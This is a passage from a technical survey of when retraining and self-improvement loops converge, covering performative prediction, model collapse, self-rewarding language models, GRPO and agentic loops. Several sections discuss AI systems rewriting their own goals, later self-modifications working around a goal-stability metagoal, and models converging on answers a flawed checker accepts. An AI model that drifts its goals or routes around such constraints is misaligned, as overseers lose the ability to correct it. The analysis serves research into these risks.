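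The proof uses the fact that almost any map can be a retraining map. With the loss from Miller and colleagues' example, μ = β = 1, and the data at g(θ), retraining applies g itself. Let T be a map whose fixed points are hard to find, and let g(θ) = 0.99θ + 0.01T(θ), which has the same fixed points. If T multiplies distances by at most 5, then g multiplies them by at most 0.99 + 0.05 = 1.04, which is barely above the threshold of 1. Approximate fixed points of g are less accurate for T, because a point that g moves by 0.001 is one that T moves by 0.1. Efficient algorithms do exist if the required accuracy is loose enough compared with the amount by which g's factor exceeds 1. The hardness result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly, with the parameters confined to a cube.

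Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the developer choose at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. Their theorem applies to no-regret learning methods, whose average loss over time approaches or beats that of the best single model in hindsight. If a developer runs such a method for T rounds and then picks one of the T models at random for each deployment, the mixture is stable to within the method's average regret per round. The result holds however the data responds to the deployed models, even if the response is discontinuous.

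One such method, which requires a strongly convex loss, is to retrain on all the data collected so far. In the example with the jump at 0.5, the predictions are then 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5, which is also the optimal prediction. If no gradient has norm greater than 1 and μ = 1, the mixture after 1,000 rounds is stable to within 0.004 on average, for any ε.

This guarantee is weaker than Banach's theorem. There may be several stable mixtures, and a stable mixture may perform badly. In Miller and colleagues' example, always deploying the model 0 is a stable mixture.

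A penalty on large predictions can restore the contraction instead. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with the highest predictions. Suppose that the average watch time of a video is its quality f* plus b times the prediction f. If the developer minimises squared error plus δ times the squared prediction, retraining replaces f with

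(f* + bf)/(1 + δ).

Retraining is a contraction whenever |b| < 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty δ makes it converge however strong the feedback b is. For example, when b = 3, retraining diverges without a penalty, but with δ = 6 the contraction factor is 3/7 and the predictions converge to f*/4.

This limit ranks the videos by quality, but it is a poor forecast because the actual watch time there is f* + 3f*/4, seven times the prediction. The penalised limit may still be more useful than the only stable point without the penalty, −f*/2, which would reverse the ranking. But the ranking is only reliable if all videos respond equally to promotion. With δ = 6, a video of quality 1 that doesn't respond (b = 0) gets a prediction of 0.14, which ranks it below a video of quality 0.8 with b = 3, whose prediction is 0.2. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that extra regularisation can eliminate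 the meaningful equilibria of the original problem.

### Outside forces and other models

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as seasons, new laws or a recession. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026), a share a of the data comes from an outside source that may change over time, and the rest responds to the model. Each retraining then multiplies the model's distance from the current stable point by at most (1 − a)εβ/μ. Outside data therefore weaken the feedback. If εβ/μ is 1.5, retraining may diverge when all the data respond to the model, but the factor falls to 0.75 when half of them come from outside.

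Data that the model does not influence can also improve the limit. Suppose that half the data in Miller and colleagues' example stay at 1 whichever model the developer deploys. The risk becomes 0.125θ² − 0.5θ, and retraining settles at θ = 0.8, with a risk of −0.32. This stable point is no longer the worst model, although the best model, θ = 2, has a lower risk of −0.5.

If the outside source keeps changing, the stable point moves and retraining lags behind it. Lee and Zrnic compare retraining with deploying the stable model in every round. They bound the total extra loss by a multiple of the initial distance from the stable point plus the total distance that point moves. For a contraction factor of 0.75, a stable point that moves by 0.01 per round and a risk that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the extra loss is at most 0.04 per round in the long run. The stable models used for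 comparison may themselves perform badly. Hardt proves that, with a large enough penalty, the effect of the initial model fades with retraining even if the environment never settles. If the environment repeats a cycle, the predictions approach a cycle too.

Other developers' models can also influence the data. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) collects the strengths of these influences in a matrix. If the matrix's spectral radius is below 1, joint retraining is a contraction in a weighted norm, just as the matrix A in the first section became a contraction after reweighting. The models then converge to a unique stable combination. The paper notes that contraction alone "does not give a performance bound".

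### Generative models trained on their own output

Text and images from generative models end up on the web, where developers collect data for the next models. *Model collapse* is the progressive loss of the original distribution when models train on the output of earlier ones.

The simplest case is a Gaussian distribution. A program estimates its mean and variance from a sample, draws a new sample from the estimated distribution, discards the old sample and repeats. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected standard deviation shrinks geometrically to zero, so the iteration converges to a model that produces the same output every time. With 100 points in each sample, the expected standard deviation halves about every 275 rounds.

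Real data can prevent this. In Bertrand and colleagues' set-up, each round starts from the previous weights and trains on the original real data plus λ synthetic examples per real example. Let θ* be the model in the chosen family that best fits the real distribution. With unlimited samples, θ* is a fixed point of retraining because it best fits both the real data and its own output.

The theorem gives a condition under which models near θ* converge to it when retrained repeatedly. Let λ be the number of synthetic training examples per real one, d the distance between the output of θ* and the real distribution, μ the curvature of the training objective at θ*, and H a bound on how fast that curvature varies with the data. Let κ = λ(1 + Hd/μ). If κ is below 1/2, the derivative of the retraining map at θ* has norm at most κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1. If the model family can represent the real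 distribution exactly, d is zero and the condition becomes λ < 1/2, or more than two real examples for every synthetic one.

This early result is only local, like Ostrowski's theorem, and doesn't specify how close to θ* the initial model must be. The condition is also stricter than necessary in some cases. For example, when a program estimates the mean of a Gaussian with known variance from unlimited data, the new mean is a weighted average of the true mean and the old estimate. Each retraining multiplies the error by λ/(1 + λ), which is below 1 for every λ.

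Bertrand and colleagues tested the theorem on image generators. Models trained only on their own output deteriorated in every experiment. On CIFAR-10, one diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, remained stable even with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. On photographs of faces, the same type of model was stable only for λ below 0.5.

### How much real data is enough

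Web data usually mix new human work with model output, and developers can't reliably separate the two. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a Gaussian version of this situation. A program starts from real samples and in every round adds a batch drawn partly from the real distribution and partly from the current model. It keeps all the data and estimates the mean and covariance without knowing which samples are real.

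Let cₜ be the expected share of the pool after round t that is fresh real data from that round. On average, round t multiplies the error in the mean by 1 − cₜ. Every round with fresh real data is therefore a contraction on average, but the contraction factor may approach 1 as the pool grows. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the estimated distribution converges to the real one if and only if the sum of the cₜ is infinite. The step sizes in Q-learning must also have an infinite sum, for the same reason.

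Any fixed share of real data in the batches satisfies this criterion, even 1%. With batches of constant size, the share can also fall toward zero, if it falls slowly enough. A share of 1/ln(t + 2) in round t is enough, but 1/√t is not. If no new real data arrive, the expected squared error in the mean stays between one and two times its initial value. The model doesn't collapse to a single point, because the program never discards its original data.

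Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the expected squared error of the mean falls in proportion to 1/N for a pool of N samples, as it would with real data alone. Above one half, the error falls more slowly. Halving it takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%. In simulations that began with 20 real samples and added 10 per round, the squared error first rose by 25% at a synthetic share of 90%, and by 62% at 99%. With a million samples and 90 to 95% of each batch synthetic, identifying and discarding the synthetic ones would help about as much as increasing the effective sample size a thousandfold.

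Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 in this way. As the theory predicts, image quality improved more slowly with a larger share of synthetic data, and without new real data it never rose above its initial level but did not worsen without limit. The improvement eventually stopped when the synthetic share was high, contrary to the Gaussian theory.

One possible reason is that real training makes errors that more data don't remove. Suppose a fixed share a of the data in each round is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model. Mixing multiplies the total variation distance to the real distribution by 1 − a. If training then adds an error of up to e, the perturbation argument from the first section guarantees only that the long-run error is at most e/a. With 10% fresh data, this bound is ten times the largest error that training can add in a single round. *Recursively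 Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) examines one such error, which comes from truncating the diffusion process. This error alone makes successive models drift away from the real data, even when a fixed share of the samples in every round is fresh.

The choice of metric affects how much human data a proof requires. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) uses the Fisher–Rao metric, which gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. For an event with two outcomes, a fall in probability from 1% to 0 is ten times as large in this metric as a fall from 51% to 50%, while the two are equal in total variation. This weighting matters because rare outcomes can disappear during model collapse. The paper's contraction bounds remain informative as the number of possible outcomes grows, and they give a different minimum rate of human data than earlier work implied.

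## Self-improving systems and language-model loops

When developers retrain a model on data it has influenced, the training procedure can stay the same from round to round, but a self-improving system may also change its goals, the rewards it learns from, or the way it makes further changes. Several papers nevertheless use contraction arguments to claim that such a process converges. Some assume the contraction factor, while others prove it only for something much simpler than the behaviour of the whole system.

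### Goals that change in ever smaller steps

An AI system that can rewrite itself may also rewrite its goals. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes giving such a system a metagoal, which is a goal about how its other goals may change. Let G(t) be the system's goals at time t, and let d be a metric on possible goals. The system should modify itself so that

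d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t − N))

for a fixed c below 1. With c = 0.5, each change of goals must be less than half as large as the one before. The system pursues its current goals most of the time and devotes the rest of its effort to the metagoal.

Goertzel then models the whole system as a probability distribution over its states, including its goals and memory. The map F takes the distribution for one long interval to the distribution for the next. He argues that F is a contraction on average, so it has a unique stable distribution that the system approaches from any starting distribution. He calls the treatment semi-formal and aims to make stable goals more likely, not to guarantee them.

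To argue for the contraction, Goertzel compares two copies of the system that start in different states and says that the metagoal shrinks the difference between their goals by a factor of c. But the metagoal only relates a system's goals to its own earlier goals, so it doesn't restrict the distance between two systems.

Suppose a goal is a number, and at each step the system moves it halfway to the nearest integer. A goal of 0.4 becomes 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05. Each change is half as large as the last, so the system satisfies the metagoal for any c above 0.5. A second system that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and also satisfies the metagoal. The distance between the two systems grows from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first step and then approaches 1. Every integer is a fixed point, so where a system ends up depends on where it started.

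For a single system whose first change in goals has size D, the metagoal implies that all the changes add up to at most D/(1 − c), by the same geometric series as in the proof of Banach's theorem. In a complete space, the goals therefore approach a limit. That limit can be as far as 10D from the original goals when c = 0.9, and 100D when c = 0.99. The metagoal sets no maximum for the first change, and a larger first change allows larger later changes.

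Random disturbances weaken even this conclusion. Goertzel expects them to keep the goals fluctuating slightly, like a damped oscillator that receives random kicks. But the metagoal supplies only the damping, without the spring that pulls an oscillator back to its resting position. Suppose that each change equals half the previous change plus fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The changes settle at a standard deviation of about 0.0115, so the pace of change looks stable, but the goals follow a random walk. After 10,000 changes, their typical distance from the starting point is 2, and it continues to grow. In this example the goals have no stable distribution. The system also fails to satisfy the metagoal, because the average size of the changes stays constant instead of shrinking by a factor of c.

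Pulling the goals towards fixed reference goals G₀ would give a real contraction. If the system replaces G with G₀ + c(G − G₀) at every step, the distance between any two sets of goals shrinks by a factor of c, and bounded noise causes only bounded deviations. However, someone then has to choose G₀, and the system converges just as reliably even if G₀ is a bad choice. The original metagoal doesn't distinguish good goals from harmful ones either, so a system can satisfy it equally well by settling on harmful goals.

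Goertzel lists seven ways in which his argument might fail. The system may put too little effort into the metagoal, or noise from the environment may outweigh it. Rare extreme events may dominate the average. The metric may omit something important, and small changes may have abrupt effects. The system may have several stable states or cycle between them. Its later modifications may work around the metagoal. Most of these are practical obstacles, but the possibility of several stable states is a gap in the argument. The halfway rule follows the metagoal perfectly and involves no noise, yet it has infinitely many stable states.

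In more flexible versions, the system may also revise the metagoal and the metric, as long as these revisions shrink too. Goertzel handles a changing metric with a fixed "super-metric" that covers goals, metagoals and metrics together, but he does not derive a contraction in it. Another version aims for a moderate pace of change instead of stable goals. Because it limits only the pace, goals that may move by 0.01 in each interval can move by 10 in 1,000 intervals, and Goertzel expects that they "may evolve radically and unpredictably". For this version he also uses Schauder's theorem, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of Brouwer's, which has the same limitations.

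### A drift model with an assumed factor

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, replace the whole system with a single number. Their goal drift index measures how far a language model's current answers have moved from its original ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and the overall distribution of answers. They model the expected drift Dₖ after k cycles of self-improvement as

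Dₖ₊₁ ≈ L · Dₖ + L · m,

where m is the average gain in quality per cycle. If L is below 1, this map is a contraction on the real line with factor L, and the drift converges to Lm/(1 − L). For L = 0.5 the limit equals m, and for L = 0.9 it is 9m.

The algebra is correct, but Sahoo and colleagues assume the recurrence and never estimate L. Elsewhere, the paper uses L differently, assuming that the drift changes in each cycle by at most L times the change in quality. This assumption alone allows the drift to keep growing for as long as the quality keeps changing, even if L is below 1. For example, if L = 0.5 and quality rises by 0.01 per cycle, the drift can grow by 0.005 per cycle.

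Their experiments allow a rough check of the recurrence. The 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B worked on 189 tasks, with 63 each in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. In each of up to 20 cycles, the model received a prompt that included feedback on its latest answer and asked for a better one. Quality scores rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming and from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, but only from 0.678 to 0.704 in truthfulness. The average gain was 0.088 over roughly nine cycles, or about 0.01 per cycle. With m = 0.01, the predicted limit of the drift is 0.01 for L = 0.5 and 0.09 for L = 0.9, whereas the measured drift averaged 0.335.

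L would have to be about 0.97 to produce a limit of 0.335. But the drift would then take about 24 cycles to get halfway to that limit, and in the experiments it levelled off within three to five. The recurrence also predicts that the drift fades to zero once quality stops improving, which would mean that the revised answers turned back into the original ones. A contraction may still describe some of these runs, but not with this formula and a single value of L.

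The paper counts a task as converged when its quality score changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row. It gives the share of converged tasks as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, and its count of 173 out of 189 matches the second figure. A stable score does not mean that the answers are good. The truthfulness tasks produced 170 violations of the paper's rules for answers, 91 of them fabrications. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same tasks without their safeguards, so the experiments do not show how much the safeguards reduced the drift. They also point out that the index measures distance from the initial model, so it can't detect a problem that the model had from the start.

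### Models that reward themselves

A self-rewarding language model generates answers, judges them and trains on its own judgments. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that the starting model's influence on their error bound decays exponentially with the number of training rounds. In their version, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to it. Each round maximises the expected reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the current model.

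With unlimited data, the exact solution for one round raises the probability of every answer to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose β = 1, so that each round squares the probabilities before rescaling them, and the model's most probable answer to some question is wrong.

| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
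| 1 | 59.5% | 38.1% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 70.9% | 29.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 85.6% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The exact update never changes which answers are more probable than others, so all the probability ends up on whichever answer was most probable at the start. If the model had begun with 40% on the wrong answer and 50% on the right one, it would have ended with 100% on the right one. The limit depends entirely on the starting model, so the map from one model to the next is not a contraction. With finite data, sampling errors can change the order, but the reward still does not depend on whether an answer is correct.

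The contraction in the theorem concerns a single number, κ, which measures the model's lack of confidence. κ is the average, over all prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. A model that is certain of every answer has κ = 1, and one that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 answers has κ = 1,000. Fu and colleagues show that if a round starts with the value κ, it ends with a value of at most A + K√κ, where A and K are the same in every round. Above its fixed point, the map κ ↦ A + K√κ is a contraction with a factor below 1/2. The contraction factor they prove therefore applies to an upper bound on the model's lack of confidence.

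The theorem bounds the probability that, after T rounds, the model is not sufficiently confident of its own favourite answer. Apart from constants, logarithms and two factors for the required confidence and the lead of the favourite over its closest rival, the bound is

(1/√n) · [1/√b + √κ₀/(1 + √(nb))^((T−1)/2)].

Here n is the number of training examples per round, κ₀ is the starting model's κ, and b is the lowest probability that any model in the run assigns to its most likely answer for any prompt. The second term in the brackets, which contains the influence of the starting model, shrinks exponentially as T grows.

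But this term was never larger than the first, because the definition of b includes the starting model, so κ₀ can be at most 1/b. With n = 10,000 and b = 0.01, the first term is 10 and the second starts at 10 or less. After four more rounds, the second term is below 0.1, and the expression in brackets has fallen from at most 20 to about 10. In general, the iteration cannot reduce the bracketed expression by more than half. Since b also covers all later rounds, the theorem assumes that the model's confidence never collapses.

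The general theorem requires a finite set of candidate models that contains the exact solution. Fu and colleagues extend it to linear softmax models, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to e^(φ·θ), with fixed features φ and trainable weights θ. They say that extending the result to transformers, which learn their own features, remains an open problem.

### Rewards from outside the model

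Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method for language models, usually gets its rewards from a separate grader or an automatic checker. It samples a group of answers to the same question and expresses each reward as the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average. Training makes the above-average answers more likely, and a penalty of strength β can keep the model close to a fixed reference model.

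An idealised version leads to a simple recursion. Suppose that a checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to all others, and let p be the current probability of a correct answer to one question. In a large group, the rescaled rewards of correct and incorrect answers differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)). If each round finds the exact optimum for these rewards, the new odds of a correct answer are the reference model's odds multiplied by

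e^(1/(β√(p(1 − p)))).

Suppose the reference model is correct half the time. With β = 2, p rises from 0.5 to 0.73 and 0.76 in the first two rounds and settles at about 0.765. Near this fixed point, each round multiplies a small difference in log-odds by 0.31, so the map contracts there. The map also has an unstable fixed point at 0.986, and a model that starts above it moves towards 1, so the map is not a global contraction. With β = 1, the map has no fixed point between 0 and 1. In that case, p rises from 0.5 to 0.88, 0.96 and 0.99 in three rounds and continues towards 1.

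This recursion ignores that actual GRPO training takes limited gradient steps and that all questions share the same weights, which means progress on one question can undo progress on another. Even in the ideal case, p is the probability that the checker accepts the model's answer, and the model converges just as well if the checker accepts bad answers.

Another method of this kind has a convergence proof that covers the weights themselves. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, study SAIL, an algorithm that repeatedly generates pairs of answers with the current model, obtains preferences between them and trains on the results. They show that the objective, which SAIL maximises, is strongly concave, but they guarantee this only close to the starting weights. If the parameter that scales the preferences in the objective is 0.1, the guarantee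 extends to a distance of about 1.7 from those weights.

Wu and colleagues extend the guarantee to any chosen ball around the starting weights by adding a sufficiently strong penalty for moving away from a reference model. Small enough gradient steps then form a contraction, and projecting the weights back into the ball does not increase distances. The limit is the unique maximum of the penalised objective inside the ball, so it depends on the penalty and the reference model as well as the preferences. The proof covers models with fixed features, where only the equivalent of the last layer changes. It also requires every change in the weights to noticeably affect the model's probabilities, which rules out flat directions.

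### Text that settles into a theme

Many language-model agents work in loops in which each output becomes the next input. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) describes two simple loops run with an 8-billion-parameter model. In the first, Tacheny instructed the model to make a sentence slightly more natural and fluent without changing its meaning. In the second, the instruction was to write a one-sentence summary and then completely negate its main idea. Tacheny reports one 50-step run for each prompt, both starting from the same sentence about the power of music to connect people.

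An embedding model turned every sentence into a point on a sphere, where sentences with similar meanings should lie close together. Tacheny converted the distances between points into similarity scores from 0 to 1, calibrated on human judgments.

| | Rewriting | Negating |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous sentence | 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the first sentence | settles near 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
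| Stable clusters | one to five, depending on the threshold | none |

Tacheny calls the first loop contractive and the second exploratory, and concludes that the prompt determines which behaviour occurs. The large difference between the runs makes sense given the two instructions. But a contraction brings together paths from different starting points, and this experiment had only one starting point. A rewriting loop that preserves meaning cannot be a contraction on all sentences, because a contraction would eventually turn a sentence about tax law and one about music into the same sentence.

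The changes between successive sentences in the rewriting run did not shrink towards zero either. The sentences had settled into a theme, but the model was still producing new wordings at step 50, so the run did not reach a fixed point or meet even the one-path condition of Goertzel's metagoal. The meaning also changed, despite the instruction to preserve it. The first sentence mentions cultures and generations, while the last says that music has been a unifying force for centuries and creates a profound emotional experience.

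The choice of space is also a problem because the loop operates on sentences, and two sentences with almost the same embedding may have very different successors, so there may be no map on the embedding space that could contract. The model also chose its words partly at random, so even the same sentence could have different successors. Testing for contraction would require starting many runs from different sentences and checking whether the resulting distributions of sentences become more alike. Tacheny describes the findings as observational and does not claim that the loops converge beyond the 50 steps.

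### When the map itself changes

Developers can also build a contraction into one part of a self-improving system. Behzadian, Daley and colleagues, in *Unrolled Policy Iteration for Tiny Recursive Models*, did this with a small network that learns sudoku from an automatic checker, without seeing any solutions. The network improves a proposed solution by repeated edits. Before each edit, an evaluator updates its internal state several times and then estimates the proposal's value. Behzadian and colleagues limited the size of the evaluator's weights so that these state updates contract with factor 0.9.

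The evaluator was trained with 2 updates per edit and then tested with 16. With the contraction, its value estimates changed about a quarter as much between the two settings as without it, and its choice of edits changed 33 times less. The success rate fell from 93.3% to 90.7%. Here the contraction factor is a design choice, and the limit is the evaluator's final estimate for one proposal.

The inner loop's contraction does not extend to the training process around it, because training changes the evaluator's weights and therefore the loop's fixed point. Behzadian and colleagues bound the errors in a single round of evaluation and improvement, but state that they do not prove convergence of the whole training process.

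The same difficulty is much greater in AI research. A laboratory that uses its models to help develop their successors changes its architectures, training data, software, tests and research problems from one generation to the next, so it doesn't repeat a fixed map. A new architecture may not have the same space of weights. A sequence of different contractions need not converge. For example, if round k replaces x with 0.5x + k, every round is a contraction with factor 0.5, but x eventually grows by about 2 per round because the fixed point moves at that rate. The bound for slowly changing maps requires all generations to share one space, one metric and a common contraction factor below 1, with a known limit on how much the map changes between rounds, and nobody can check these conditions for research methods that don't exist yet.

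## What convergence proofs require of the environment

Tabular Q-learning converges to the optimal values of a finite MDP if the program keeps trying every action in every state and uses suitable step sizes. The theorem also assumes that the rules never change, that the program observes everything relevant, that it can recover from any mistake, and that no other agent is learning. An open-ended environment, whose states, tasks or rules are not fixed or fully known in advance, can violate all of these assumptions, though weaker results often still hold.

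### When the rules change

Suppose that each round applies a contraction with factor q, after which the fixed point moves by at most δ. Let eₖ be the distance between the iterate and the current fixed point after k rounds. The contraction multiplies this distance by at most q, and the move adds at most δ, so

eₖ₊₁ ≤ q · eₖ + δ.

As with the inexact iterations in the first section, the added terms form a geometric series. The initial error shrinks to zero, but a lag of up to δ/(1 − q) remains. At q = 0.99 this bound is 100δ. The bound is tight, because if the fixed point keeps moving in one direction by δ each round and each round closes exactly 1% of the gap, the gap grows until 1% of it equals δ.

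The error tends to zero if and only if the fixed point's moves do. If the moves shrink to zero, we can restart the argument from later rounds with a smaller δ, which brings the error below any chosen level. Conversely, after round k the iterate lies within q · eₖ of the old fixed point and within eₖ₊₁ of the new one, so if the errors tend to zero, the distance between successive fixed points does too. The fixed point itself need not converge. If it moves by 1/k in round k, always in the same direction, it eventually gets arbitrarily far from its starting point, but at q = 0.99 the error after 10,000 rounds is about 0.01 and keeps falling.

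*Distributed Optimization with Streaming Data* (2026) likewise splits the error into an initial part that decays geometrically and a part that accumulates the drift. *Tracking solutions of time-varying variational inequalities* (2024) proves that any algorithm that contracts towards the solution of each fixed problem has a tracking bound when the problem changes. *Asynchronous and Distributed Tracking of Time-Varying Fixed Points* (2018) also allows for an imperfectly known map, where an extra error of up to ε per round raises the long-run bound above to (δ + ε)/(1 − q).

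A learning program usually has only noisy observations of the map, as in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026), so the step size also matters. Suppose q = 0.9, the fixed point moves by 0.001 per round in one direction, and each observation has independent noise with standard deviation 1.

| Step size | Lag | Scatter from noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.02 |
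| 0.034 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

When the environment changes, smaller steps average out more of the noise but make the estimates lag further behind. Shrinking step sizes of 1/n, which satisfy the conditions for Q-learning to converge in a fixed environment, do worst here. The lag grows in proportion to n and reaches about 91 after 100,000 updates.

The timing of the changes also matters. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* measures performance by the sum of squared distances to the current fixed point. Without noise and with q = 0.9, a single jump of 1 adds about 5.3 to this sum, while a hundred moves of 0.01 add about 0.9.

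A fixed but slightly wrong model of the environment leads to a bound of the same form. Shen and Jaillet (2026), in *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management*, study hotel pricing, where guests change or cancel bookings up to 14 days later. Their program fills in the missing revenue from a fixed model of customer behaviour. They prove that tabular Q-learning then settles to within order ε/(1 − γ) of the optimal values, where ε measures the model's error. They also tested a deep Q-network in simulations calibrated on 61,619 bookings. In 10 scenarios, behaviour shifted but kept the form that the model assumes, and using the model raised revenue significantly in 5 of them, by up to 12.4%. When behaviour no longer had that form, revenue fell by 1.4 to 2.6%. The bound helps only if ε is small, which is hard to verify for changes that the model's designers did not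 anticipate.

### When the program can't see the whole state

A camera image, unlike the state of an MDP, rarely contains everything that matters for what happens next. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024) proves that Q-learning can still converge if the process is ergodic, which here means that its long-run averages converge. For each observation-action pair, the average reward and the frequencies of the next observation must approach limits, and the pair must keep recurring. The Q-table then converges to the optimal Q-function of an auxiliary MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities are these limits.

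Their example is a machine that breaks whenever a hidden fault condition is present. A repair works only if the condition is absent. The condition is present 60% of the time if it was present one step earlier, and 10% of the time otherwise. A broken machine costs 1.5 per step, a repair costs 1, and γ = 0.7.

A repair succeeds 40% of the time if it is made as soon as the machine breaks, and 60% of the time if it is made one step later. A program whose only input is whether the machine works now learns to repair it immediately, at an expected discounted cost of about 1.66. It can't learn to wait one step because its input is the same whether the machine has just broken or broke long ago. A program whose input also includes whether the machine worked one step earlier learns to wait one step before repairing, which lowers the cost to about 1.59.

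The limit also depends on how the program explores. Kara and Yüksel's program repairs at random in half of all steps, and 53% of its attempts to repair a broken machine succeed. If it repaired in 90% of steps, most of these attempts would come soon after a breakdown, and only 42% would succeed. This changes the auxiliary MDP and may change its best policy. If a repair costs 1.3 instead of 1, the program learns to repair a broken machine when it explores with 50% repairs, but learns never to do so when it explores with 90%. The table converges in both cases, but the program doesn't learn in either case that waiting one step would help.

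Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, show that Q-learning converges to the true optimum if every action has the same optimal value after any two histories that look the same to the program. Each history defines its own Bellman operator, but all the operators contract with factor γ towards the same fixed point. Neither their order nor the exploration policy therefore affects the limit, as long as every state-action pair keeps recurring.

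In one of Majeed and Hutter's examples, four hidden states produce only two observations. Two of the states look identical, but the first always leads to the other observation and the second does so only half the time. The rewards make up for this difference, so with γ = 0.9 both states are worth about 4.74, and Q-learning finds this value. The condition that identical-looking states share the same optimal action values is also necessary, because a table with one entry per observation and action can't hold two different values. Few real tasks will meet this condition exactly. Majeed and Hutter also cite an older result that, when states are hidden, the best policy can be arbitrarily better than the best fixed rule that maps each observation to an action.

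When a program can't observe the full state, remembering more can reduce the resulting loss. Kara and Yüksel bound the loss from treating the last N observations and actions as the state. The bound is small if those observations largely determine the probabilities the program should assign to the hidden states, whatever probabilities it assigned before. A short window is not enough if older information stays relevant, such as a password that is shown once and needed much later.

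Hidden states add to the difficulties that function approximation already causes in an MDP. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) proves that linear evaluation of a fixed policy converges if the process is ergodic and its dependence on the distant past fades fast enough. Linear Q-learning converges only in special cases, such as when the features group observations and actions into bins.

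### When mistakes are permanent

An agent can't try every action in every state infinitely often if one of those actions destroys it. Many proofs rule this out by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without this assumption.

The theorem concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Such an agent's expected future reward must approach the best still achievable from its current situation. This standard is lenient, because an agent in a trap meets it by doing as well as anyone could in the trap. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of future rewards. The theorem also requires the No Heaven assumption, that in the true environment the agent's value does not approach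 1, which would mean near-maximal reward forever.

Under these assumptions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event remains accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of limited length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Applied to the agent's destruction, this means the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world normally has many ways to destroy itself.

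The proof shows that the agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If it tried some plan only finitely often in such a situation, its whole experience would also fit another environment, in which a further attempt brings maximal reward forever. That environment is computable, so the agent must be asymptotically optimal there too, but it would fall short forever because it never makes the attempt. If each attempt at one of these plans has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows.

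A weaker standard, which requires optimal performance only on average over time, leads to almost the same conclusion. Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents from the literature that meet one of the two standards, and all three keep trying everything whether or not the No Heaven assumption holds.

The theorem does not limit how long the disaster takes to arrive, which can be a very long time. Suppose that on its n-th visit to a state, a program explores with probability 0.5/n by choosing between two actions at random, and otherwise avoids the dangerous one. If the dangerous action has a 1% chance of destroying the program, the program has about a 96% chance of surviving its first million visits. Its chance of survival falls to one half only after about 10¹²⁰ visits. The same argument applies on a practical timescale if the program explores often or its world has many different dangers.

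The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality. A Bayesian agent that maximises its expected reward may stop exploring when it expects another test to lose more reward than it gains. In an example from the paper, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. After a failed test at step 100, the agent assigns a 1 in 103 chance that the second action will ever give a reward. Another test would forgo a certain 0.5, so with γ = 0.9 the agent never tests again, even if the second action starts giving 1 at step 150.

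Another option is to leave exploration to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues' agent Mentee hands over control when it expects to learn enough from watching the mentor. In the limit, it does so only rarely and performs at least as well as the mentor. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but the agent can be no safer than the mentor's exploration.

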